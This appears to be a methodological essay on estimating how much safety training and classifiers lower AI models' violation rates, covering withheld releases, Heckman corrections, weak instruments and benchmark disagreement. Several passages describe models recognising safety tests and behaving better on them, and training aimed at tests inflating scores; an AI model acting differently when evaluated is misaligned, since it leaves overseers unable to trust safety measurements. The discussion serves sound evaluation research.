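An invented example shows how such decisions affect an estimate. Developers finish six models, two at each of three levels of hidden risk, and give 5 units of safeguard to one model in each pair, chosen at random. Each unit lowers the violation rate by 4 percentage points. They release a model only if its violation rate is below 50%.

| Hidden risk | No safeguard | 5 units |
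|---|---|---|
| Low | 40%, released | 20%, released |
| Medium | 60%, withheld | 40%, released |
| High | 80%, withheld | 60%, withheld |

Across all six models, the safeguard lowers the average rate from 60% to 40%, or −4 points per unit. Among the three released models, the averages are 40% without the safeguard and 30% with it, so the estimate is only −2. The estimate is half as large because the safeguard made the medium-risk model fit for release, and including that model raises the average for released models with the safeguard.

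The developers chose safeguards at random, so D is unrelated to hidden risk across all six models. D becomes related to hidden risk only among the released models, so even a perfect instrument would not help.

The spending method could help correct for unreleased models if spending revealed hidden risk. Its first step compares models with the same spending, which would then have the same risk, so missing some risky models wouldn't matter. This fails if developers decide whether to release a model based on the same score that the analyst later uses, because the score depends on luck as well as risk.

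### Heckman's two steps

Heckman's correction treats release as a yes-or-no decision with its own equation. A developer releases a model if G + N > 0, where

G = g₀ + g₁D + g₂X + g₃W

N is the developer's hidden reasons for releasing, which follow a standard normal distribution, and W is something that affects release but not measured safety. Suppose that the unobserved causes of violations are U = κN + e, with N and e unrelated to D, X and W. If developers hold back models that they know to be unsafe, κ is negative. Among released models, the average of N is no longer zero, and

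E(Y | released, D, X, W) = a + bD + cX + κ × φ(G)/Φ(G)

The ratio φ(G)/Φ(G) is the *inverse Mills ratio*, the same quantity as the generalized residual for a developer that adopts a safeguard. It too is largest when the decision was unexpected. The analyst first runs a probit of release on D, X and W for all finished models, then regresses Y on D, X and the estimated ratio using only the released models. The analyst again needs to adjust the standard errors.

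In the next example, W is an outside obstacle to launching, such as a shortage of computing power for serving users. The violation rate is 60 − 4D − 10N, plus noise.

| Safeguard | Obstacle | Chance of release | Inverse Mills ratio | Average rate among releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 50% | 0.80 | 52.0% |
| 5 units | No | 84% | 0.29 | 37.1% |
| None | Yes | 16% | 1.53 | 44.7% |
| 5 units | Yes | 50% | 0.80 | 32.0% |

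Comparing the first two rows gives an effect of −3 per unit, and comparing the last two gives −2.5. The first and last rows have the same chance of release and so the same ratio. Their rates differ by 20 points over 5 units, which gives the correct effect of −4 per unit. Only W makes that comparison possible. Without W, the correction would depend entirely on the assumed normal curve, as it does for yes-or-no safeguards without an instrument.

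If developers also choose safeguards in response to hidden risk, the analyst needs both W and the earlier instrument, Z. The probit then uses Z in place of D, and the second step is two-stage least squares with the ratio as an extra covariate.

The first step also needs data on unreleased models. A wage survey records the age and education even of people without jobs, but there is no such survey of AI models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the two companies' internal debates, including whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. If they did, outsiders might not know how many models were missing from the data, let alone which safeguards those models had.

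### What could serve as W

A government restriction is one candidate for W, since the developer doesn't make the decision alone. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that in June 2026 OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. But officials acted on security concerns, so they would be more likely to hold back a dangerous model. Their review could also prompt changes to the model. Both would link W to measured safety.

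The date of a developer's annual conference seems less connected to any one model's risk, because developers choose it well ahead. They also like to have something to launch there. However, rushing to meet the date could directly raise violations, just as rushing to match a rival's launch could. The conference may also have too little influence on release decisions in the cases that matter. According to Beaumont, OpenAI announced the day before its own conference that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

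### Delayed, restricted and split releases

Some held-back models are missing from the data only temporarily. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025) and released it on 5 August (Fortune, 2025). Data collected in late July would have left out a model that was available a month later, perhaps with stronger safeguards because of the delay.

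Other models reach only selected users. In September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). The first users were a small group working on cyber defence, and Google planned to widen access once it considered the model robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Anthropic had similarly restricted Mythos Preview in April.

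The direction of the bias depends on why developers hold models back, so a single κ can't describe the decisions about both GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview. GPT-6.1 Astra had poor alignment scores, so leaving it out makes the remaining models look better aligned. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely for its hacking ability and considered it better aligned than its other models, so leaving it out makes the remaining models look worse on a test of alignment. On a test of how much a model helps hackers, leaving it out would probably make them look safer.

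Anthropic published safety results for Mythos Preview, so an analyst can include the model despite its limited release. Including it reduces the selection problem, though developers also choose which results to publish.

Anthropic has since released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gives it only to a few trusted partners. A tester with access to both could run the same harmful requests on each. Because the underlying model is identical, the difference in violation rates would measure the effect of the lifted safeguards without a proxy for hidden risk or an inverse Mills ratio. It would not measure the effect of safety training that the two forms share.

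## Partial disclosure, imperfect safety scores and few independent releases

Outsiders can compare Claude Fable 5 with Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic has explained how the two differ. For most releases, outsiders don't know which safeguards the developer used or how much of each. Published violation rates are also less reliable than they appear. Even a complete dataset would contain only a few dozen releases, many from the same companies.

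### What developers disclose

The broadest survey of disclosure comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They checked whether 13 companies publish 100 kinds of information about their flagship models. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, although part of the fall may be due to stricter criteria. These are some of the results that matter most for a comparison of safeguards:

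| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A list of safeguards added after the main training | 8 |
| Which risk each safeguard addresses | 5 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |
| Risk tests from before release, published at release | 4 |
| Which other models this one derives from | 7 |

Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI test their safeguards and publish the results. An analyst could start with at most eight companies. A list of safeguards gives only a yes or no for each, not an amount.

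Wan and colleagues scored the flagship models of May 2025, which companies have since replaced. A newer audit, *What Carries Forward?* (2026), covers 41 entries from 17 model families. But it examines only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and developers do much of their safety training in later stages.

The reports that California's SB 53 requires will help a little. They must give a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also include risk assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But none of this measures how much safety training the model received. Ratings of whole companies, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), can't explain why one of a company's models is safer than another released in the same period,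 because both have the same rating.

Even a disclosed safeguard may not be the one in use. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models online. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but none lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. A company can also change a safety classifier without changing the model. An analyst who takes D from a launch document and Y from a test six months later may be combining two different releases.

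### Errors in the recorded safeguard

Random errors in the recorded amount of a safeguard are the easiest to deal with if they are unrelated to everything else. If these errors make up half the variance of the recorded amount, ordinary regression estimates only half the true slope, even without hidden risk. With a valid instrument and a linear model, they do little harm because they end up in the first-stage residual.

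A control function with a squared term or a probit curve loses this protection. Its residual mixes recording errors with the developer's private reasons, and a single coefficient can't correct for both.

Yes-or-no safeguards are harder, because their errors can't be random in this sense. If a release has a classifier, the record can only be right or too low, and if it doesn't, the record can only be right or too high. Let α₁ be the share of releases with the safeguard that the record misses, and α₀ the share without it that the record wrongly includes. If these shares are the same at every value of Z, then

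recorded adoption = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁) × true adoption

instrumental-variable estimate = b / (1 − α₀ − α₁)

In the earlier example of a yes-or-no safeguard, the instrument raised adoption by 34 percentage points and lowered the average violation rate by 6.8 points, so the effect was −20 points. Suppose 30% of the developers that use the safeguard never mention it. Recorded adoption rises by only 24 points, and the estimate becomes −28.6, which overstates the safeguard's benefit. An audit of a few releases could reveal the 30%, and the analyst could then multiply the estimate by 0.7 to correct it.

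That repair fails if nondisclosure depends on the developer or the model, which seems likely. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the number of safety-related words in a model's documentation depended more on who made the model than on its popularity or technical features. Meta and Google used many such words, while Qwen used few. A safeguard score based on counting these words would therefore mostly reflect which developer made the model.

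A lack of public documentation is also weak evidence that a safeguard is missing. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audited the documentation of 14 image and video generators for tests related to child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and others had no public documentation of this kind, but the paper warns readers not to conclude that these generators have no safeguards.

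Companies also choose whether to answer researchers' questions. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that did not.

Dropping the releases with missing information can make a valid instrument invalid. Suppose that in the four-release example from the first section, developers describe their safeguards only when the violation rate is below 44%. Release 1, at 45%, is then dropped. The remaining release with Z = −1 has 5 units and a rate of 43%, while the two with Z = 1 average 6 units and 36%, so the estimate is −7 instead of −4. The instrument is no longer valid because the only release left with Z = −1 is a risky model.

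### Safety tests that disagree

Problems with Y begin with the choice of test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. Eighteen models completed three of them. R-Judge asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it carries out. Here are four of the 18, with higher scores meaning safer:

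| Model | R-Judge (safe records correctly cleared) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the safest of all 18 on AgentHarm and the worst on this R-Judge measure. The tests measure different behaviours, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But an analyst who estimates a safeguard's effect on one test learns little about its effect on the others.

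Some of the scores also reward things other than safety. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task the model completes, so a model that tries and fails looks safe. A program that calls every R-Judge record unsafe gets a headline score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. If an instrument such as a chip shortage made models less capable, scores like AgentHarm's could improve with no change in safeguards.

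Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.02 between the R-Judge measure in the table and AgentHarm. Their first results, from seven models, had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what two unrelated rankings would produce. The 18-model correlation is also fragile, because leaving out a single developer can move it as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

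The disagreement extends beyond agents. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal. Within the safety groups, the benchmarks' rankings of the models often agreed only weakly. One popular bias benchmark agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

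Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, looked for the source of such disagreements. They split five benchmarks into prompts and scorers (the judge model and its scoring rules) and tried all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Changing the scorer moved a typical model's violation rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. The scorer had the larger effect in 8 of the 13 models, and they call this result suggestive because their sample is small. One set of prompts gave a violation rate of 97% with its own scorer and about 12% with another.

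A harsh scorer doesn't bias a linear regression's comparison of releases if it adds the same number of points to each one. Taking violation rates from developers' own reports biases the comparison badly if each developer uses a different scorer. Using a common scorer doesn't fully solve the problem. The models at the two ends of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's ranking mostly stayed there, but one in the middle moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination of test and scorer. An analyst could at least choose the test before looking at the results and report the estimate under several scorers.

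### Better scores without safer behaviour

Training aimed at the test causes an error that a perfect instrument can't remove. The measured violation rate is again R + M, the rate in ordinary use plus the test's gap from it. With an instrument and no covariates, the estimate is

Cov(Z,R) / Cov(Z,D) + Cov(Z,M) / Cov(Z,D)

The first term is the effect of safety training on ordinary use. Suppose it is −4, and that each unit of safety training also lowers M by 1.5 points because the training material resembles the test. The second term is then −1.5, and the estimate is −5.5. The correction for D has worked, in that −5.5 is the true effect of safety training on the test score, but the effect users experience is −4.

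Models that recognise tests create the same problem even if they were never trained on the test material. Suppose one more unit of safety training lowers the violation rate in ordinary use from 40% to 36%, but also leads the model to recognise a tenth of the test cases as tests and commit no violations in them. The measured rate then falls from 40% to 32.4%, an apparent effect of −7.6 percentage points, nearly twice the real effect of −4.

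Knowing how much of a test a developer has trained on would help, but none of the 13 companies in the transparency index discloses how much its training data overlaps with even its capability tests. An analyst could instead write a new test after the models finish training, keep it private, and estimate the effect again. If the new test covers the same behaviour, the difference between the two estimates would show roughly how much familiarity with the old test contributed. Models could still recognise the new test as a test. Samples of real conversations might solve that problem, but developers hold them.

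### Thousands of prompts, a few dozen releases

More prompts make each violation rate more precise, but they don't add releases. The variance of a measured rate has two parts:

variance between releases + Y(1 − Y) / number of prompts

In the hospital study, the regression on 45 open-weight models left an unexplained standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points. With 270 prompts per model, chance in the models' responses contributes a standard deviation of at most 3 points. Because variances add, even unlimited prompts would reduce the unexplained standard deviation only to 14.5 points.

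In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger tests of this kind. They gave 30 models ordinary office tools and asked them to do clearly unethical things, such as filter women out of a list of job applicants. Each model faced every combination of 108 scenarios, five languages, six kinds of social pressure and two sets of standing instructions, for a total of 6,480 trials per model and 194,400 in all.

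Harmful actions rose from 2.76% of trials to 13.64% when the standing instructions no longer told the model to refuse unethical requests. In a regression, the odds of a harmful action were 11.47 times as high, with a 95% interval of 6.54 to 20.10. This interval treats all the trials from one model as a single *cluster*, a group whose results may be correlated. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 5.6, and treating every trial as independent would give an interval of about 5.3 to 5.8. The two ratios are different quantities, but the clustered interval is about 13 times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

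The clustered result is still clear because every model was tested with both sets of instructions. Bonás and colleagues could conclude much less about differences between models. They sorted the 30 models into four price groups of only six to nine models each, and no comparison between languages within a group was significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) never made a tool call that could have carried out a harmful request. Zero violations in n independent trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so the limit would be 0.05% if all 6,480 trials were independent. But if a model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, it has had only 108 independent trials, and the limit is 2.8%.

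If a probit or logistic regression has a separate constant for each model, a model with no violations under any condition adds no information about the safeguard, and software often drops it. Dropping such models from a comparison between releases would remove the safest ones, much as ignoring withheld models removes the riskiest. The analyst should keep them in the data with zero violations, or use a harder test.

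A model can also score zero because it can't use the tools. Bonás and colleagues checked for this by giving the models harmless versions of 11 requests, which they completed 82.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its harmless trials, so its score of zero isn't explained by an inability to use the tools.

### When the instrument is weak

The number of releases matters most in the first stage. Analysts usually judge an instrument's strength by the *first-stage F statistic*, which compares how much of D the instrument explains with how much it would explain by chance. A useless instrument has an F of about 1. With one instrument and n independent releases, the expected value is roughly

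F ≈ 1 + n × p² × Var(Z) / Var(V)

Suppose both variances are 1 and the first-stage slope, p, is 0.3. Then 45 releases give an expected F of about 5, and it takes about 100 to reach 10. Recording errors in D lower F further. If their variance is also 1, the expected F for 45 releases is only 3.

Economists long treated an instrument as strong enough if F was above 10. Lee, McCrary and colleagues showed in 2022 that with one instrument, the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is guaranteed to cover the true value 95% of the time only if F exceeds about 105. At a slope of 0.3, that would take more than 1,100 releases. This threshold is for the worst case, and Angrist and Kolesár have argued that the usual interval is badly inaccurate only when the hidden causes of D and Y are very strongly correlated. An analyst of AI releases doesn't know how strong that correlation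 is, so it seems better to use an interval that is valid however weak the instrument is.

The *Anderson–Rubin test* provides one for the linear model:

1. Pick a candidate value for the effect, b₀.
2. Subtract b₀D from each release's violation rate. If b₀ is right, what remains is U and a constant, which a valid instrument shouldn't predict.
3. Regress the remainder on Z and the covariates, and test whether the coefficient on Z is zero.
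4. Repeat for many candidates. The interval consists of every b₀ that passes.

The test never divides by the first-stage slope, so a slope near zero can't wreck it. For an example, suppose the estimate is −4 and U = 3V + e, where V has a standard deviation of 1 and e has a standard deviation of 2. With a cutoff of 2 for the t statistic, a candidate passes if

F × (b₀ + 4)² / [(b₀ + 1)² + 4] ≤ 4

| First-stage F | Usual interval | Anderson–Rubin interval |
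|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8.2 to 0.2 | below −1.6, or above 17.6 |
| 5 | −7.2 to −0.8 | −30 to −2 |
| 10 | −6.3 to −1.7 | −9.6 to −2.4 |
| 50 | −5.0 to −3.0 | −5.4 to −3.2 |

With an F of 5, the data can't rule out an effect of −30 points per unit, and the usual interval hides this. With an F of 3, the interval has no lower end at all. That looks absurd, but it is the right answer when the instrument has barely moved the safeguard. (The test protects against a weak instrument, not against one that affects violations directly.)

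### Standard errors for two steps and few developers

The standard errors in the control function's second regression need adjusting because errors in the estimated residuals don't cancel out. If the first-stage slope is off by chance, each release's residual is off by that error multiplied by that release's value of Z.

In the example with an F of 5, ordinary software counts only the leftover noise, e, and reports a standard error of √(4/5), or 0.9. The correct figure is √(13/5), or 1.6, because uncertainty about V adds back the variance of 3V, which is 9. The unadjusted interval would run from about −5.8 to −2.2, whereas even the usual interval runs from −7.2 to −0.8.

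Taylor and Wulff derive the corresponding adjustment for a control-function probit. They add another term for average effects, because calculating the effect uses the estimated residuals a second time. Stata's standard errors for these effects omit that term, but including it changed the results by about 1% in most of their examples and by at most about 3% when the model was correct. Omitting this term is therefore a much smaller concern than omitting the main adjustment.

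The proxy method from the previous section, which infers hidden risk from spending, also depends on a first step. *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables* (Yang and Kimoto, 2026) develops standard errors for methods of this kind. It also reports a more basic problem with a version of the Ackerberg method. Applied to 1,944 observations from 401 Chilean factories, the method gave four different solutions that all fitted the equations perfectly. Skilled labour raised output in some of them and lowered it in another. A few dozen releases could easily leave as much ambiguity.

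The easiest way to get two-step standard errors is to *bootstrap*, which means repeating the analysis on resampled data. For AI releases, the analyst would:

1. Draw developers at random with replacement, taking all of a developer's releases each time.
2. Run the first stage on the new sample and compute new residuals.
3. Run the second regression with those residuals.
4. Repeat thousands of times and measure how much the estimate of b varies.

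Drawing whole developers matters because releases from one company share staff, methods and money. Suppose 45 releases come from nine developers with five each, Z is the same for all of a developer's releases, and the unexplained parts of D have a correlation of 0.5 within a developer. The variance of the first-stage slope is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent releases. The 45 releases estimate the slope as precisely as 15 independent ones would, and the expected F falls from 5 to about 2.4. Software that assumes independence will report a much higher F.

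Wang and colleagues' strongest result was a correlation of 0.72, across 19 models, between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to manipulated prompts. When they resampled developers, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. They treat the result as descriptive, which is sensible with so few developers.

The developer bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few developers. If three of ten developers were exposed to an event, about 3% of the bootstrap samples will include none of them and can't produce an estimate. With so few developers, the standard formulas for clustered data also tend to give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

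A *wild bootstrap* often does better. It keeps every developer in the sample and, for each one, randomly either flips the signs of all its residuals or leaves them all unchanged. The analyst can combine it with the Anderson–Rubin test to deal with weak instruments and few developers at once. With five developers, though, there are only 32 patterns of signs, and each has a mirror image that gives an equally extreme result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%, so no effect could be significant at the 5% level, however large.

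### Releases that depend on one another

Grouping by developer assumes that different developers' releases are independent. Many aren't, because anyone can modify an open-weight model and publish the result. Nine of the 13 models that Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested are modified versions of this kind, including three altered to stop them refusing requests. Two of those three stayed near the unsafe end of the ranking whichever prompts and scorer were used, excluding one scorer that rated nearly every response unsafe.

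If another company fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models, the new release inherits some of Llama's hidden risk. The analyst should group releases by their original model as well as by developer, which leaves even fewer independent groups. Desai and colleagues, for example, resampled 31 model families instead of 53 models. The analyst often can't tell which models are related, because only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index say what their flagship model derives from.

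*Distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs, is harder to handle because one developer's safeguards can then change another developer's violation rate. This makes the estimate itself wrong, which wider standard errors don't fix.

In the exposure example from the section on instruments, the more exposed developers added 4 units of safeguard after an event and the less exposed added 1. Their violation rates fell by 22 and 10 points, which gave the correct effect of −12/3 = −4 points per unit. Now suppose the less exposed developers train their models on outputs from the more exposed developers' models, and each unit of safeguard in the original models lowers the violation rates of the models trained on them by 1 point. The 4 added units then lower the less exposed group's rate by another 4 points, so it falls by 14 points instead of 10, and the estimate shrinks to −8/3, or about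 −2.7.

The safeguard now protects users of two groups of models, so it has become more valuable, yet it looks less effective. An analyst could add the original model's safeguards to the regression as a second endogenous variable. That would require a second instrument, such as the original developer's exposure to the event, and a record of which models had learned from which. Companies have little reason to publish that record.

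## Testing how much the answer depends on the assumptions

Every correction that uses an instrument Z assumes that Z affects violations only through the recorded safeguard. This assumption is probably at least slightly wrong for any accident or new law used as Z. The analyst can still calculate how wrong it would have to be to overturn the result, and can sometimes also compare the corrected estimate with the result of an experiment.

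### How a small direct effect becomes a large error

Let s again be the instrument's direct effect on the violation rate. Without covariates, the two equations are

Y = a + bD + sZ + U

D = h + pZ + V

Substituting the second into the first gives

Y = (a + bh) + (bp + s)Z + (bV + U)

In a large sample, a regression of Y on Z therefore estimates bp + s. Two-stage least squares and the linear control function both divide this by the first-stage slope, p, so they estimate b + s/p.

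Suppose the true effect is −4 and the direct effect is −0.5. The estimate then tends to −4.5 if the slope is 1, and to about −5.7 if the slope is 0.3.

We can't estimate the direct effect s from the data, because the data determine only the slope p and the sum bp + s. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (Lee, 2026) shows that with one instrument, every candidate value of the true effect b is consistent with the data for some value of s. If the slope is 1 and the estimate is −4.5, the true effect could be −4 with a direct effect of −0.5, or zero with a direct effect of −4.5.

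Adding the residual doesn't help. In the four-release example, Z always equals D − 5 − V, so the rule that generated the violation rates has more than one form:

Y = 60 − 4D + 3V

Y = 55 − 3D + 2V − Z

Both models give exactly the same four rates, so the rates can't show which model is right. In the second, each unit of safeguard lowers the rate by only 3 points, and the instrument directly lowers it by another point. More general models have the same problem. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Parametric Separable Models* (2024) proves that a broad class of control-function models without covariates has no testable implications beyond some regularity and support conditions.

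### Allowing for a range of direct effects

Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, developed methods for analysts who believe that the direct effect is small but not exactly zero. The simplest one takes three steps:

1. Choose a range of believable values for s.
2. For each value, subtract sZ from the violation rates, estimate the effect again and calculate its 95% interval.
3. Report one interval that contains all of these intervals.

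If the true s is in the range, one of the intervals uses the right assumption and covers the true effect 95% of the time. The combined interval contains that one, so it covers the true effect at least 95% of the time.

Suppose the estimate is −5.7, the first-stage slope is 0.3, and the analyst believes that s is between −0.5 and 0. For simplicity, suppose also that every estimate has a standard error of 1. If there is no direct effect (s = 0), the interval runs from −7.6 to −3.7. If s is −0.5, the estimate moves to −4 and the interval runs from −6.0 to −2.0. The combined interval runs from −7.6 to −2.0, which still excludes zero.

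The analyst can instead describe s with a probability distribution. If s has a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the estimate becomes −4.8 and its variance rises from 1 to 1 + (0.125/0.3)², or 1.17. The 95% interval is then −7.0 to −2.7. It is narrower because the distribution gives little probability to the ends of the range, but its coverage is guaranteed only on average over that distribution.

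Conley and his co-authors applied their methods to retirement saving, the demand for margarine and the returns to schooling. In two of the three applications, the results stayed informative even with the exclusion restriction substantially relaxed.

These methods usually rely on ordinary confidence intervals, which are unreliable when the instrument is weak. Lee instead uses the Anderson–Rubin test, without requiring the coefficient on Z to be close to zero. A candidate effect passes if that coefficient is statistically compatible with any direct effect in the chosen range.

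Lee's interval can be much wider than the one from combining ordinary intervals. In the earlier example with a first-stage F of 5, the Anderson–Rubin interval ran from −30 to −2. If the slope is 1/3 and the direct effect could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, Lee's interval runs from −44 to −0.7, while combining ordinary intervals gives −9.9 to −0.3. In published data, Lee found that the two methods almost agreed for retirement saving, where the instrument is strong, but that Lee's intervals were much wider for a study of schooling with weaker instruments.

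Ignoring an instrument's direct effect on the outcome is riskier with more data. Lee simulated an instrument whose direct effect was a tenth of the standard deviation of the unobserved causes. A test that assumed no direct effect should have rejected the true answer 5% of the time, but did so 17% of the time with 100 observations and 61% with 500. The rate rose because the larger sample made the wrong answer more precise.

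### Refitting a probit correction

Taylor and Wulff extended the approach to the control-function probit in November 2026. The first stage stays the same. In the second stage, the analyst adds sZ to the index with s fixed at an assumed value, fits the other coefficients and calculates the average effect. The analyst repeats this for every value in the range and combines the resulting intervals. Alternatively, the analyst can draw values of s from a distribution, refit the model for each draw, add random sampling noise and report the middle 95% of the results.

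In the earlier probit example, the coefficient on the safeguard was −0.4 and the coefficient on the residual was 0.3. Let Z be the predicted amount of safeguard, so that the first-stage slope is 1. If the analyst assumes that each unit of Z directly lowers the index by 0.1, the two coefficients become −0.3 and 0.2. In this example, a change of 0.1 in the index changes the probability by about 3.9 percentage points, so the average effect of a small increase in the safeguard shrinks from 15.5 points per unit to 11.6.

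Taylor and Wulff recommend stating the direct effect in percentage points. Safety researchers can argue about whether a law would lower violation rates by 2 points on its own, but few would have an opinion about an effect of 0.05 units on an index. The index also has different scales before and after the analyst adds the residual, which differ by a factor of √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the hidden causes of the choice and of the outcome. Suppose an analyst chooses a distribution for s on the first scale but enters it on the second. When uncertainty about s dominates, a 95% interval then covers the truth only 88% of the time if ρ is 0.6 and 76% if ρ is 0.8, and a larger sample does not fix this.

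One application re-examines a study of family clans and bank borrowing in China. The original researchers argued that people in places with strong Confucian clans borrow less from banks. Their instrument was distance to the nearest academy where the philosopher Zhu Xi had taught. The data cover 9,074 people in 68 prefectures, 13.7% of whom borrow from banks. One more unit of clan strength (on a log scale) lowers the chance of borrowing by 3.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. The linear and probit estimates are the same.

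Distance might also affect borrowing through education or attitudes to banks. Taylor and Wulff calculated how large such a direct effect would have to be to change the result, per unit of log distance (roughly a 2.7-fold increase in distance). A fairly small direct effect, 0.69 percentage points, is enough for the 95% interval to include zero. The estimate changes sign only at about 4.4 points, which is as large as the whole association between distance and borrowing. In a linear model with one instrument, the sign always changes at that point, because b + s/p is zero when bp + s = 0.

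Both numbers would be worth reporting for a safety comparison, although neither measures the size of the direct effect. The range the analyst chooses for s matters a great deal. In Taylor and Wulff's simulations, the combined interval always contained the true effect when the true s was inside the assumed range, and never did when it was outside.

Sometimes the analyst can measure a direct effect in a group whose choices the instrument couldn't have changed. In Taylor and Wulff's Catholic-school example, this group is pupils at American public schools. Almost none of them went on to Catholic high schools, yet those with a Catholic background were more likely to graduate. An earlier study estimated this direct effect at 3.6 points. In Taylor and Wulff's own data, a direct effect of 2.7 to 3.4 points would be enough to remove the estimated benefit of Catholic schools.

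For AI, a similar group might be models that finished safety training before a chip shortage began. If safety training is the recorded safeguard, the shortage can't have changed it for these models. A link between the shortage and their violation rates would therefore reveal a direct effect, perhaps because developers dropped an output filter to save computing power. The analyst would still have to assume that the shortage had a similar direct effect on later models.

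### Placebo outcomes and spare instruments

A *placebo outcome* is one that the safeguard can't affect but that has the same hidden causes as the outcome of interest. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (2023) proves that the design is invalid if the instrument Z is associated with such an outcome after controlling for the covariates, because Z then either is related to the hidden causes or has a direct effect. Narrow safeguards are the easiest to test this way. For example, an instrument for Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers shouldn't predict how often a model follows harmful orders in a simulated hospital.

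A null result is much less informative with only 45 releases. If the instrument has a standard deviation of 1 and there is as much unexplained variation as in the hospital study (about 15 points), the coefficient on Z would have a standard error of 15/√45, or 2.2 points. The test would then miss a direct effect of 4 points more than half the time. If the first-stage slope were 0.3, a direct effect of that size on the main outcome would shift the estimate by 13 points per unit of safeguard.

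A placebo test can also miss a direct effect specific to the main outcome. For example, if evaluators made only their agent tests harder after the Hugging Face incident, a placebo test on disinformation scores would not detect the change.

An analyst who has more instruments than safeguards can run an *overidentification test*, which checks whether the instruments give similar estimates of the safeguards' effects. Suppose there is one safeguard and two instruments. A one-unit increase in the first instrument raises the level of the safeguard by 1 unit and lowers the violation rate by 4 points, which gives an effect of −4. A one-unit increase in the second raises the level by 0.5 units and lowers the rate by 3 points, which gives −6. If the difference is too large to be chance and the safeguard has the same effect on every model, at least one instrument is invalid, but the test doesn't show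 which. If the effect varies between models, both instruments could be valid and give different estimates because they influenced different developers.

Two invalid instruments can also give the same estimate. If the first had a direct effect of −1 and the second −0.5, both could give an estimate of −5 when the true effect is −4. This could easily happen with AI releases. If developers add one unrecorded filter for every two units of safety training, estimates based on a law and on an accident would overstate the effect of training by the same amount.

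*A Bootstrap Specification Test for Semiparametric Models with Generated Regressors* (2022) tests a related implication of the control function, that Z shouldn't help predict violations once the model includes D and the residual. With a single instrument and a linear first stage, D and the residual determine Z, so the test can check only the assumed shape of the equations. The Hausman test that Guo and Small suggest for curved effects has a similar limit, because it checks the additional instruments that the control function creates but assumes the original one is valid.

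### Checking the correction against an experiment

An experiment can test the whole correction at once. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde took a job-training programme that had assigned people at random, replaced its control group with people from national surveys, and applied the usual statistical corrections, including Heckman's. Many of the corrected estimates were far from the effect measured in the experiment, even some that passed standard specification tests.

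An AI developer could run a similar check. It would copy several models, give each copy a randomly chosen amount of safety training, and measure the effect on violations. An outside analyst who hadn't seen the result would then apply the control function to the developer's ordinary releases, for which staff had chosen the safeguards after private tests. The two estimates should agree if they cover the same safeguard, the same test and similar models.

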